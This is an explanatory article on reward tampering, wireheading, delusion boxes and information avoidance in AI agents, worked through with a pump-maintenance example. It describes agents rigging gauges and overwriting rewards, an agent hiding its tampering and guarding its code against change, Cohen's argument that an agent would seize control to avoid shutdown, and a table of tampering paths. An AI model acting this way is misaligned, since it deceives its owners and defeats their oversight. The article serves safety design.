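# Artificial agents that value comfortable beliefs over accurate ones

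## Rewards that depend on the world, on observations or on beliefs

An artificial agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions to make some number as large as possible. The number may be the score in a game, the profit of a trading account, or a rating that a person types in. The agent's designer decides whether it depends on how the world actually is, on what the agent's sensors report, or on what the agent believes. The reports and beliefs usually match the world, but when they don't, an agent scored on them may do better with an overly favorable picture of the world than with a correct one.

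Computer scientists have treated agents that prefer comfortable beliefs as a safety problem since at least 2011, because an agent that can fake its own inputs may score higher by faking them than by doing its job. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, such as those who turn down a free medical test or stop checking their investments when the market falls. The two groups use much of the same mathematics but share little vocabulary, and they sometimes use the same word for different things.

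### States, observations and beliefs

Suppose an agent runs a pump that works with probability 0.8 and is faulty otherwise. The agent can inspect the pump, which reveals its condition with certainty and carries no penalty. It can also repair the pump, which carries a penalty of 0.3 and leaves it working. A working pump is worth 1 and a faulty one 0. A gauge shows the pump's condition, and in some variants the agent can set the gauge to any reading it chooses.

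The *state* is how the world actually is, which in this example means whether the pump is sound. If the agent can tamper with the gauge, the state also includes whether the gauge reads correctly. An *observation* is what the agent receives through its sensors or other inputs, such as the gauge reading or the result of an inspection. A *belief* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states. Before it reads the gauge or opens the casing, the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the pump being sound. This kind of problem, in which the agent must act on observations without seeing the state, is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

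To get from one belief to the next, the agent needs a *world model*, an account of how states change and of what observations they produce. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes the model as two sets of probabilities: P(s′|s,a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and P(o′|s′), the chance of observing o′ in that new state. The agent updates its belief in two steps. It first runs the old belief b forward through the effects of its action, which gives a predicted probability m for each possible new state:

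$$m(s') = \sum_s b(s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

Once the observation o′ is in, the agent turns this prediction into its new belief b′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{m(s')\,P(o'|s')}{\sum_x m(x)\,P(o'|x)}$$

The second step weights each possible new state by how likely that state made the observation, then divides by the total over all states x so that the probabilities add up to one. Wei assumes that the agent already has the correct model. Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that agents acting in complicated surroundings will have to learn their models. A learned model can be wrong about gauges as easily as about pumps.

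The observation is the only random part of the update and, once it arrives, arithmetic determines the new belief. An agent with this rule built in therefore cannot simply choose a favourable belief about the pump. It can only act to bring about favourable observations or prevent unfavourable ones. Many systems have no such rule built in. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also counts the internal state of a recurrent neural network as a belief state. Such a network learns how to update its beliefs during training, which can distort the updates.

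### Three agents in charge of one pump

A *reward* is a number that an agent receives, or that its designers train it on, at each step. A *utility function* is the function whose expected value designers build the agent to maximize. They differ partly in where the number comes from. Hibbard's agents compute their own utility from their history of actions and observations, while a reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward from outside. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, fit both into one framework by making the reward a component of the observation, so that the reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the current value of that component.

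Any of three agents can be in charge of the pump, and each loses 0.3 in reward for a repair. The condition agent gets a reward of 1 if the pump works and 0 if it doesn't. The gauge agent gets 1 if the gauge reads "sound" and 0 if it reads "faulty". The confidence agent's reward is the probability it assigns to the pump being sound, so it gets 1 when it is certain the pump is sound and 0.5 when it considers sound and faulty equally likely.

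| Agent | Reward depends on | Collects full pay on a faulty pump when |
|---|---|---|
| Condition agent | the state | never |
| Gauge agent | an observation | the gauge reads "sound" |
| Confidence agent | a belief | the agent is certain the pump is sound |

The owner of the pump wants the condition agent, which is also the hardest to build, because a reward can't be connected directly to the state. Something has to measure the state first. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the difference with a function d. A principal looks at the state and gives an "inner" reward, which passes through d before reaching the agent. Because d is itself part of the state, the agent can influence it. If d leaves the inner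 reward unchanged, the agent receives what the principal intended. If d always returns 1, the agent receives the full reward regardless of the pump's condition.

In a real plant, a condition agent's reward depends on a measurement it cannot influence, such as the report of an engineer who opens the casing at the end of the month. If the agent can influence that report, it is a gauge agent.

Rewarding observations is a common mistake. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives utility when its observations pass a test, whatever state produced them. In active inference, a framework for modelling agents used in neuroscience and robotics, the most popular way to specify a goal is as a probability distribution over preferred observations. Wei shows that one can translate such a preference into an ordinary reward on states by averaging over the observations that each state would produce. The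 translation is sound, but if "faulty pump, rigged gauge" is a possible state, the translated reward still gives that state full credit for the observations it produces.

Beliefs cause a different confusion, because they enter the planning of every agent that can't see the state, the condition agent included. Such an agent has to rate an action by the reward it expects:

$$R(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

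This is only an average of state rewards, although it looks like a reward on beliefs and the POMDP literature describes it as one. Changing only the agent's belief, while the pump stays the same, distinguishes the two cases. The condition agent then predicts a different reward but receives the same one, whereas the reward the confidence agent receives changes.

Everitt and colleagues use "belief-based rewards" in a third sense, for Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from the states in the agent's learned world model. Hibbard wanted the agent to be accurate. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He infers from the silence that they are resting in the kitchen, and from that he judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a motive to avoid delusions that would make his picture of them inaccurate. The proposal uses belief as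 a stand-in for the state of the world, and is not meant to reward cheerful beliefs for their own sake.

### Comfort as a term in a formula

*Belief-based utility*, in economics, is utility that depends on what the agent believes as well as on what happens. Duraj and He (2019) model it formally in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*. A person waits several periods for an outcome. In each period, the person gets positive or negative utility from the change in belief since the period before, and at the end gets utility from the outcome itself. Total utility is the sum of these. In one of the paper's examples, a woman is waiting to hear about a job, and each day without news makes rejection more likely. She sets an email filter to hold back anything from the firm until Friday afternoon. The filter has no effect on whether she gets the job. It changes only how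 her beliefs move during the week, which in this model affects her utility directly.

*Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) writes the reward as a state-dependent part plus a belief-dependent part, which can measure uncertainty or the information gained. Such a term rewards the agent for knowing more, whether the news is good or bad. A *comfort term* also belongs in the belief-dependent part, but it rises when the agent believes that things are well. An agent that is certain its pump is faulty would receive the full reward for certainty and no reward for comfort.

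Economists who include beliefs in a person's utility are usually modelling something the person feels, such as anxiety, hope or pride. In a machine, "comfort" refers only to a term in what the machine maximizes and implies no feeling. When the confidence agent believes the pump is healthy, its program returns a larger number. A designer could add such a term by accident. Rewarding a maintenance agent for reporting a high probability that the pump is sound, when nobody opens the pump afterwards to check, would probably have this effect.

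### Altering the evidence, not looking, and interpreting it favourably

An agent can conclude that a faulty pump is fine in several ways, and the owner gets the same wrong report each time. It can set the gauge to "sound", which breaks the link between the pump's state and the observation. It can leave the casing shut, which keeps that link intact but unused, so its initial belief of 0.8 stands. Or it can open the casing, find a cracked bearing and attribute it to ordinary wear, which breaks the update from observation to belief.

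In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, is the general form of such altered evidence. The older word is *wireheading*, which means raising a reward signal by interfering with how it is measured or delivered, without doing the task. It goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their own brains. Hibbard (2013) recalls the experiment in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*.

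Some bad behaviour looks similar but falls outside the definition. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and that soon learns to do both by turning in circles. Its designers rewarded the wrong thing, but the robot does not corrupt any measurement.

Altering the evidence also doesn't always produce a false belief. A gauge agent that rigs its gauge may still assign a high probability to "faulty" and receive its reward anyway. The reading is then false, and it misleads anyone else who relies on the gauge. The confidence agent can't benefit in this way because a reading helps it only if it changes the agent's belief, and an agent that remembers setting the gauge and updates properly has no reason to change its belief in response.

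People protect valued beliefs in similar ways. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes three strategies: strategic ignorance, which is avoiding sources that may hold bad news; reality denial, which is failing to update properly on bad news; and self-signaling, which is producing the evidence oneself. In the paper's example of self-signaling, a person with worrying symptoms takes on strenuous activities partly as proof that nothing is wrong. This only loosely resembles rigging a gauge, since the person really does complete the activity and errs in treating it as impartial evidence. Reality denial more closely resembles the case of the cracked bearing. It is usually called *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning steered toward a conclusion wanted in advance. An agent that has a fixed world model and applies the update formula exactly cannot engage in it.

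### Information avoidance

Not looking is the hardest of these to recognize from outside, because agents and people ignore most available information for good reasons. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free.

Awareness here means knowing that the information exists, without necessarily knowing what is in it. For example, a lecturer may know that the students' ratings have come in but not how bad they are. The condition about cost is needed because someone who skips an expensive medical test may dread the result or may just be saving money, and the decision alone isn't enough to tell which. Golman and colleagues likewise exclude people who ignore information to save attention. The pump inspection is free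 for the same reason. If an agent knows that it can inspect the pump and leaves the casing shut anyway, saving resources can't be the explanation.

In discussing methods of avoiding information, Golman and colleagues use a broader definition that includes inattention, biased interpretation and even forgetting. Grouping these together is reasonable for people, since the same motive can drive all of them, but in a machine they need different remedies, so it is better to reserve "information avoidance" for declining to look. A designer can force an agent to inspect the pump at every step, and the agent may still misread what it finds.

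Standard economic theory leaves little room for any of this. Information is worth exactly as much as it improves decisions, and useless information can be ignored at no cost, so nobody should turn down a free inspection unless ignorance brings a strategic advantage. Golman and colleagues accordingly divide the motives in two. Hedonic avoidance happens because knowing would hurt, whatever one did with the knowledge. Strategic avoidance happens because knowing would change what somebody does later. That somebody may be oneself, as when a speaker declines to watch a recording of an earlier talk for fear of losing confidence before the next one. It may be another party: a union leader can choose not to poll the members about management's first offer, so that management can't count on their being ready to accept. (Bénabou and Tirole's "strategic ignorance" covers both distress and loss of motivation,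 so "strategic" is broader in their usage.)

In a machine, the counterpart of the hedonic motive is a comfort term in the reward, which a designer can look for. The strategic motive can arise even when the reward does not depend on beliefs at all. A condition agent, rewarded only for the state of the pump, could still gain from ignorance if the result of an inspection would lead it or its operator to make later decisions that are worse by its present utility function.

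## Checking whether the agent can raise its score by changing what it observes

The gauge agent collects its full reward whenever the gauge reads "sound". Before building such an agent, a designer needs to know whether it could set the gauge itself, and whether it would score higher by doing so than by looking after the pump. Ring and Orseau studied a general version of this problem in 2011. They imagined four kinds of ideal agent, each able to rewrite its own observations, and argued that three of the four would do so.

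### An ideal agent and its delusion box

All four agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and assigns a program n bits long a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its probability. AIXI drops programs that conflict with its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No real computer can do this calculation, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this as the main difficulty with AIXI. Ring and Orseau accept the limitation because they want to study the best strategy, and only an incomputable agent is certain to find it.

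An agent's history h is the sequence of its past actions and observations. Its prior, ρ, gives the probability of each possible next observation o after the agent takes an action a. To rate an action, the agent averages over those observations. To rate the history that results, it adds the utility of that history to the value of the best action it could take next:

$$v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o|ha)\,v(hao)$$

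$$v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_a v(ha)$$

Here u is the utility function, and w is the horizon function, which weights each step by how far in the future it lies. Each agent takes the action with the highest value.

The delusion box sits between the agent and an "inner environment", which for the pump agent would contain the pump, the casing and the real gauge. The box applies a function d to each observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. This function can leave the observation unchanged, change one number or replace the whole input. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box, which sets d, and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The box passes everything through unchanged until the agent writes a different program. The agent doesn't know about the box at first, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think the box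 probably exists. They also assume that nothing in the inner environment can read the box's program.

The four agents share all of this and differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | Utility at each step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward component of the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | the next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all steps, with the weight halving each time |
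| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | minus the prior probability ρ(h) of its whole history | only the step that lies m steps ahead |

### How sure the reinforcement-learning agent has to be

Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 1 that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box, because it can program the box to replace its reward with 1, the maximum. But the agent may earn nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there, so its choice depends on how confident it is that the box exists.

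Let P be that confidence, and let r be the agent's average reward for honest work. If the agent tries the box, it gets 1 per step with probability P and at worst 0 otherwise, so it can expect at least P. If it works honestly, it gets r in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, so it can expect at most Pr + (1 − P). Trying the box is sure to be the better choice once

$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

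An agent that averages 0.5 for honest work will therefore start using the box by the time it is 67 percent sure that the box exists (1/1.5), and one that averages 0.94 will do so by the time it is 94 percent sure (1/1.06). Agents with difficult tasks earn little from honest work, so they will tend to start tampering sooner.

An honest agent can average 0.94 on the pump by inspecting it each round and repairing it only if it finds a fault. It scores 1 in the 80 percent of rounds when the pump is sound and 0.7 in the others, so its average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94.

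The agent may well switch earlier than the formula requires, because the derivation assumes the worst about the box and the best about honest work. Suppose that honest work on the pump earns a score of 0.94 per round whether or not there is a box, that the agent has 100 rounds left, and that one attempt shows whether the box works. The agent scores 94 over the run if it never tries the box, 100 if it tries and succeeds, and 99 × 0.94, or about 93, if it tries and fails. An attempt is therefore worthwhile once the agent is about 14 percent sure that the box works. The threshold is this low because a failed attempt loses only one round of honest work, while a successful one raises the score in every round.

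If the gauge agent already knows that it can set the gauge, P is 1. Rigging the gauge then earns 1 per round, while honest work earns 0.94. The whole difference comes from rounds with a faulty pump, when a repair earns 0.7 and a false reading earns 1. An agent that rigs the gauge would match an honest one while the pump was sound, but would never repair a faulty pump.

A penalty of more than 0.3 for each false reading would make the repair the higher-scoring choice, provided the agent can't alter how the penalty reaches it. Ring and Orseau's agent overwrites its whole reward, so it would overwrite the penalty too.

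### Agents that overwrite everything they see

The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace the reward component of its observation. The rest can pass through the box unchanged, so the agent can still see the world and reason about it. Ring and Orseau compare its behavior to human drug use, but point out that, unlike a drug user, the agent loses none of these abilities.

The goal-seeking agent has no separate reward to replace, so it has to make the box produce observations that meet its goal. According to Statement 2 it will do this too. Let n be the number of observations in the shortest sequence that meets the goal, and l the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal honestly. Since utility halves with every step of delay, the agent will use the box at the latest when

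$$P > 2^{\,n-l}$$

Suppose the goal is for the gauge to read "sound" twice in a row, and an honest repair takes nine steps. The agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. This threshold is low because finishing seven steps earlier multiplies the utility by 128. If honest work is just as quick, the threshold rises to 1 and the box offers no advantage. While the box is producing the two readings, the agent receives nothing from the real gauge.

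Statement 3 is that an agent scored on its predictions will also use the delusion box, though designers might expect it to care about the truth. Such an agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it can predict an environment reliably, where ρ(q) is the prior probability of that environment. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the environments still in contention, so an environment with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 mistakes to learn. Learning only that the environment contains a box takes fewer, because environments with a box have a higher combined prior than the particular one the agent is in. Once the agent considers a box more likely than not, it can program the box to output something trivial, such as endless zeros, and predict that output. Its predictions will then be perfect, but it will learn nothing more about the pump.

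These two agents block real observations as a side effect of how they score, because real observations would interfere with the ones they need. Neither agent has a comfort term, and neither gains anything from believing that the pump is sound.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent scores highest when its history was very improbable beforehand, because an improbable history rules out many environments. Observations that the agent itself programmed can't rule out many environments. If it programs the box to output zeros, every environment that contains a box will produce zeros, so the agent can't tell them apart.

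Suppose that environments with a box have a combined prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ and the true environment has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Using the box lets the agent rule out environments without one, but this lowers ρ(h) only to 2⁻²⁰ at best. To lower it further toward 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent needs real observations, which the box blocks while in use. This is the reasoning behind Statement 4, that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently. It may still use the box occasionally, for instance to establish that one exists.

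Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, which goes well beyond their result. A knowledge-seeking agent in charge of the pump would have a good reason to open the casing, but none to repair anything it found there. Hibbard similarly objects that such an agent's utility function is too specialized for the many tasks people want agents to do. He proposes computing utility from the agent's world model. Later work on knowledge-seeking agents has mostly changed how the agents measure what they learn.

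### Which steps Ring and Orseau proved

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", and they say these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard also notes that the arguments look formal but are incomplete as proofs.

For the reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents, the algebra is sound if one accepts the limits on the value of each choice, but Ring and Orseau assume without proof that P ever gets high enough. The argument about the prediction-seeking agent relies on an approximate count of errors. Statement 4 covers only an "optimal" knowledge-seeking agent, one that plans with full knowledge of its true environment. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

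The assumption about P can fail. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes programs that run simplified versions of AIXI in small mazes. In one experiment, Aslanides gave the agent a prior under which the squares next to it were probably traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap, and it lost 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never found out. An agent with an equally pessimistic prior about touching its gauge would never discover that it could set the gauge. This gives a designer little safety, because a prior that discourages experiments in general will also keep the agent from learning its job.

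In another of Aslanides's demonstrations, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves as Ring and Orseau predicted. The maze contains a reward dispenser and a special tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors. After the agent visits the tile, every observation carries the largest reward the software can represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. At first it searches for the dispenser, but as soon as the tile is within six steps, it goes straight there instead. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same reward.

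This is an illustration more than a test. The agent heads for a tile it has never visited, so its model must already have included what the tile does, and Aslanides made the payoff far larger than anything available from the dispenser. The result confirms that a reward-maximizing planner will take such an opportunity if its model contains one. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines the separate, empirical question of whether systems that learn by training come to behave this way.

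### What the agent still has to lose

Ring and Orseau then drop the assumption that nothing can harm the agent. They place its code inside the environment, where other things can read and change it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 for each step at which its code is still the original.

In a simplified case, they argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. The only possible change in this case turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its box to output zeros. Until that happens, the agent gets full reward from the box, so it only has to prevent the change. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents need real observations to avoid danger, but they have to overwrite those observations to score. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs its code intact, but it learns nothing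 just by surviving, so it keeps exploring, though more cautiously.

Once a gauge agent has rigged its gauge, the main threat to its score is the owner, who might replace the gauge or reprogram the agent. An agent that plans far enough ahead would therefore gain by hiding the tampering, so the designer can't rely on the agent's own reports to reveal it.

### Whether the agent can tell the signal from the world

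Ring and Orseau begin with an agent that already suspects it has a delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent would have a reason to look for one. When a designer sends a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward, and no observation can prove this conclusion wrong.

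Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent could explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which reward equals the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which reward equals the number in the camera's image. Both models fit the data perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

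The agent can tell the models apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the experiment refutes the distal model, the one the designer intended. From then on, the way to maximize reward is to control what the camera sees. The gauge agent could run the same test by setting the gauge to "sound" once while the pump was faulty.

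The magic box measures how good the world is, which no real designer can do. But even a perfect measurement has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and the argument applies to that channel. The argument depends on several assumptions, each of which has exceptions.

Cohen first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns reward. One objection is that training may produce an agent that repeats whatever earned reward in the past and has no model of reward. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks but not for agents that must handle new tasks as they come up.

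His example shows that a capable agent must work out what counts as success in a new game, but not that it would go on to pursue the reward signal after discovering that the signal can differ from success. People also learn the scoring rules of new games quickly, and most of them don't then try to edit the score file. How far one accepts the conclusion for trained systems depends largely on whether they would pursue the signal in this way. This difficulty doesn't arise for an agent that explicitly computes and maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does.

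The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Such an agent should test its two models if both are plausible and it has a long future, but not if it considers one a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he thinks normal progress in reinforcement learning would tend to produce agents that satisfy it.

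He also assumes that the agent doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start. A chess program probably would, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and registers the result. An agent that already has to understand computers, cameras and people needs only a little more detail to represent the proximal model.

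One of the Hear This Idea interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by blocking the camera a few times during training and signaling that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the signal must also reach the agent through some channel. If the designer presses a button to cancel a reward, the agent can adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button", which fits all the data and is only slightly more complicated. He left open whether enough such additions could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider. A few training rounds with a deliberately false gauge on the pump would therefore help less than one might hope.

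Next, the agent must be able to run the experiment easily. A chess program that can only move pieces has hardly any way to run it, while an agent with many possible actions probably has several. Designers can deliberately break this assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes reward only for the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and by then the agent has received all of its rewards, so nothing it does to the outside world can raise them. They concede that nobody could run the agent in practice. The agent can also still influence the operator while they are in the room together.

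The remaining assumptions concern power. Cohen assumes that an agent with enough possible actions could take lasting control of its reward, and the published argument includes the further assumption that an advanced agent would beat people in a contest for control if winning is possible. When an interviewer proposed tamper-proof wiring and a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, Cohen answered that he already expected taking control of the reward to be hard and that the agent would probably have to take over the world to succeed. His reason, which resembles Ring and Orseau's survival result, is that if the agent did anything less, people would notice and switch it off, and it would lose all its future reward.

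The argument needs these last assumptions only for its most alarming conclusion. An agent can rig a pump gauge without taking over anything. If it plans only a month ahead and nobody checks the gauge for a year, the threat of a shutdown won't deter it. A designer who doubts that any machine could overpower its operators still has reason to take the part about the camera seriously.

### Listing the paths from action to reward

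In practice the designer should list every path by which an action could change the reward without changing the condition of the pump. It has to be the pump's condition in particular, because a rigged gauge is also part of the state of the world. The easiest way to make the list is to start at the reward and work backwards through everything it depends on:

| Link between the pump and the reward | Action that raises the reward and leaves the pump faulty |
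|---|---|
| Sensor on the pump | shielding or cooling the sensor so that it registers normal conditions |
| Gauge and wiring | setting the reading, or sending a false signal down the wire |
| Stored readings | deleting or editing bad entries |
| Program that computes the reward | changing the code, or the memory that holds the result |
| Person who confirms the result | sending a misleading report, or steering the person to another pump |

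The list depends on what the agent can do as well as on how the plant is wired. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent with enough hacking skill to take over the computer it runs on can tamper with its reward there. So the fourth row may be empty for a simple controller but not for a more capable agent attached to the same pump. The designer should redo the list whenever the agent gets new tools or a stronger model.

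The list won't catch a badly chosen reward, such as the one that led Ring and Orseau's robot to turn in circles. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends treating that problem differently from tampering. A reward that measures the wrong thing needs a better definition, but preventing tampering requires an architecture in which the agent doesn't control the reward signal and can't gain control of it later. Rewriting the gauge agent's instructions, for example, would still leave it able to set the gauge.

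For each path that remains, the designer can compare the agent's score from using it with the 0.7 it would get for honest work on a faulty pump. Faulty pumps are the right comparison because an agent that inspects first can choose to tamper only when it finds a fault. The designer needs to close any path that would score more than 0.7 on a faulty pump after any deduction for using it. The average score for honest work, 0.94, would suggest that the agent has only 0.06 to gain and that a small deduction for tampering would be enough to deter it.

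## Calculating whether the agent gains or loses by looking

An agent that can't tamper with its gauge may still be able to skip an inspection by leaving the casing shut. A designer can check whether the agent would gain by this by calculating its expected utility with and without the inspection. The first value minus the second is the *value of information*. It can't be negative if the inspection takes no time or resources and the agent cares only about outcomes and updates by Bayes' rule. This result is known as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, although L. J. Savage had reached it in 1954.

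### Why free information can't hurt the condition agent

Let p be the probability that the condition agent assigns to the pump being sound. The agent expects p if it leaves the pump alone. It expects 0.7 if it repairs the pump, whatever the pump's condition. The best it can expect is therefore

$$V(p) = \max(p,\ 0.7)$$

With p at 0.8 and the casing shut, the agent leaves the pump alone and expects 0.8. If it inspects first and repairs any fault it finds, it expects the 0.94 calculated earlier. The inspection is worth 0.14, all of which comes from repairing faults that the agent would otherwise have left in place.

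The general proof relies on V being convex, which means its graph can bend upward but never downward. The expected utility of any single action is a belief-weighted average, so it changes linearly as the beliefs change. V is convex because it takes the highest of these straight lines at each belief. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) builds its analysis on this property.

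The proof also needs the rule that the expected posterior equals the prior. Let P(o) be the probability of observation o, and let q(o) be the agent's probability that the pump is sound once it has seen o. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the pump is sound and the agent sees o. Adding this up over every possible observation gives back p:

$$\sum_o P(o)\,q(o) = p$$

For the inspection, this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. An agent that expected the evidence to raise its confidence on average should have been more confident already. Because V is convex, its average over the possible posteriors is at least its value at their average:

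$$\sum_o P(o)\,V(q(o)) \;\ge\; V\Big(\sum_o P(o)\,q(o)\Big) = V(p)$$

The left side is what the agent expects if it looks before acting, and the right side is what it expects if it doesn't. Informally, an agent that has seen a free result can still do whatever it would have done without it.

Free information can still be worth nothing. De Lara and Gossner prove that it has positive value only if some possible result would make a previously optimal action suboptimal. Suppose the agent can listen to the pump, which raises p to 0.9 a third of the time and lowers it to 0.75 otherwise. Leaving the pump alone is best whenever p is above 0.7, so listening is worthless because neither result would change what the agent does. Information is worth most to an agent that is undecided. At p = 0.7, repairing the pump and leaving it alone are equally good, and an inspection is worth 0.21.

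Good's proof covers an agent that learns something for certain, such as the exact reading on the gauge. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the gauge in bad light that makes "sound" more likely but leaves the agent unsure what the needle showed.

### Adding a comfort term

A comfort term undermines the informal argument that looking can't hurt because the agent can ignore the result. The agent can disregard the result when it decides what to do, but it can't go back to the belief it had before.

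Suppose the agent's utility includes an extra amount λc(p). The function c gives the comfort of each belief, and λ sets how much comfort counts. The term uses the value of p just after the agent has chosen whether to look and has seen any result, but before it repairs anything. The gain from inspecting is then

$$0.14 + \lambda\,[\,0.8\,c(1) + 0.2\,c(0) - c(0.8)\,]$$

The sign of the bracket depends on the curvature of c:

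| Comfort c(p) | Casing shut | Average after inspecting | Effect of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (linear) | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| p² (convex) | 0.64 | 0.8 | favors looking |
| √p (concave) | 0.894 | 0.8 | opposes looking |

The linear term has no effect because the expected posterior equals the prior. With √p, good news raises comfort by 0.106, while bad news lowers it by 0.894. Although good news is four times as likely, the agent still loses 0.0944λ on average by looking. It refuses the free inspection once this loss exceeds 0.14, which happens when λ is above about 1.48.

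The confidence agent is therefore less alarming than it first appears. Its reward is linear in p, so its expected reward is 0.8 with the casing shut and 0.94 if it inspects, the same as the condition agent's. As long as it applies Bayes' rule with a correct model, it can expect to become more confident only by making the pump more likely to be sound. It would behave differently if it could choose its beliefs.

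The timing of the comfort term also matters. If the designer applies it after the repair instead of before, an agent that inspects always ends up certain that the pump is sound, because it either found no fault or fixed one. Inspecting then always brings the full comfort of λ, so no value of λ makes the agent refuse to inspect.

With the term in its original place, the agent's willingness to look depends on its prior:

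| Prior probability that the pump is sound | Worth of an inspection without the comfort term | Agent refuses when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.035 | 1.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 1.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The agent most readily refuses to inspect the pump when it thinks the pump is probably faulty. With λ at 1, it refuses when p is below about 0.59 and inspects when p is higher. These refusals do limited harm because the agent repairs the pump anyway when p is below 0.7, so the owner pays for some unnecessary repairs. Once λ is above 1.4, the agent also refuses at some priors where it would leave the pump alone, so some faulty pumps stay in service.

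### Patients who stay away from the doctor

Economists developed this kind of calculation to describe people. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended expected utility theory to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know what it will be. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) applied that model to patients who can learn their diagnosis for free.

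In Kőszegi's model, s is the best health the patient can reach given the diagnosis, and l(s,t) is the health lost if treatment t doesn't suit it. The patient's utility u depends on expected future health, and t* is the best treatment to choose without a diagnosis. The patient refuses to find out if

$$u(E[s]) - E[u(s)] \;>\; u(E[s]) - u(E[s - l(s,t^*)])$$

The left side is the emotional loss from the news, which is positive only if u is concave. The right side is the benefit of choosing the correct treatment. For the pump agent with a √p term, the left side is 0.0944λ and the right side is 0.14.

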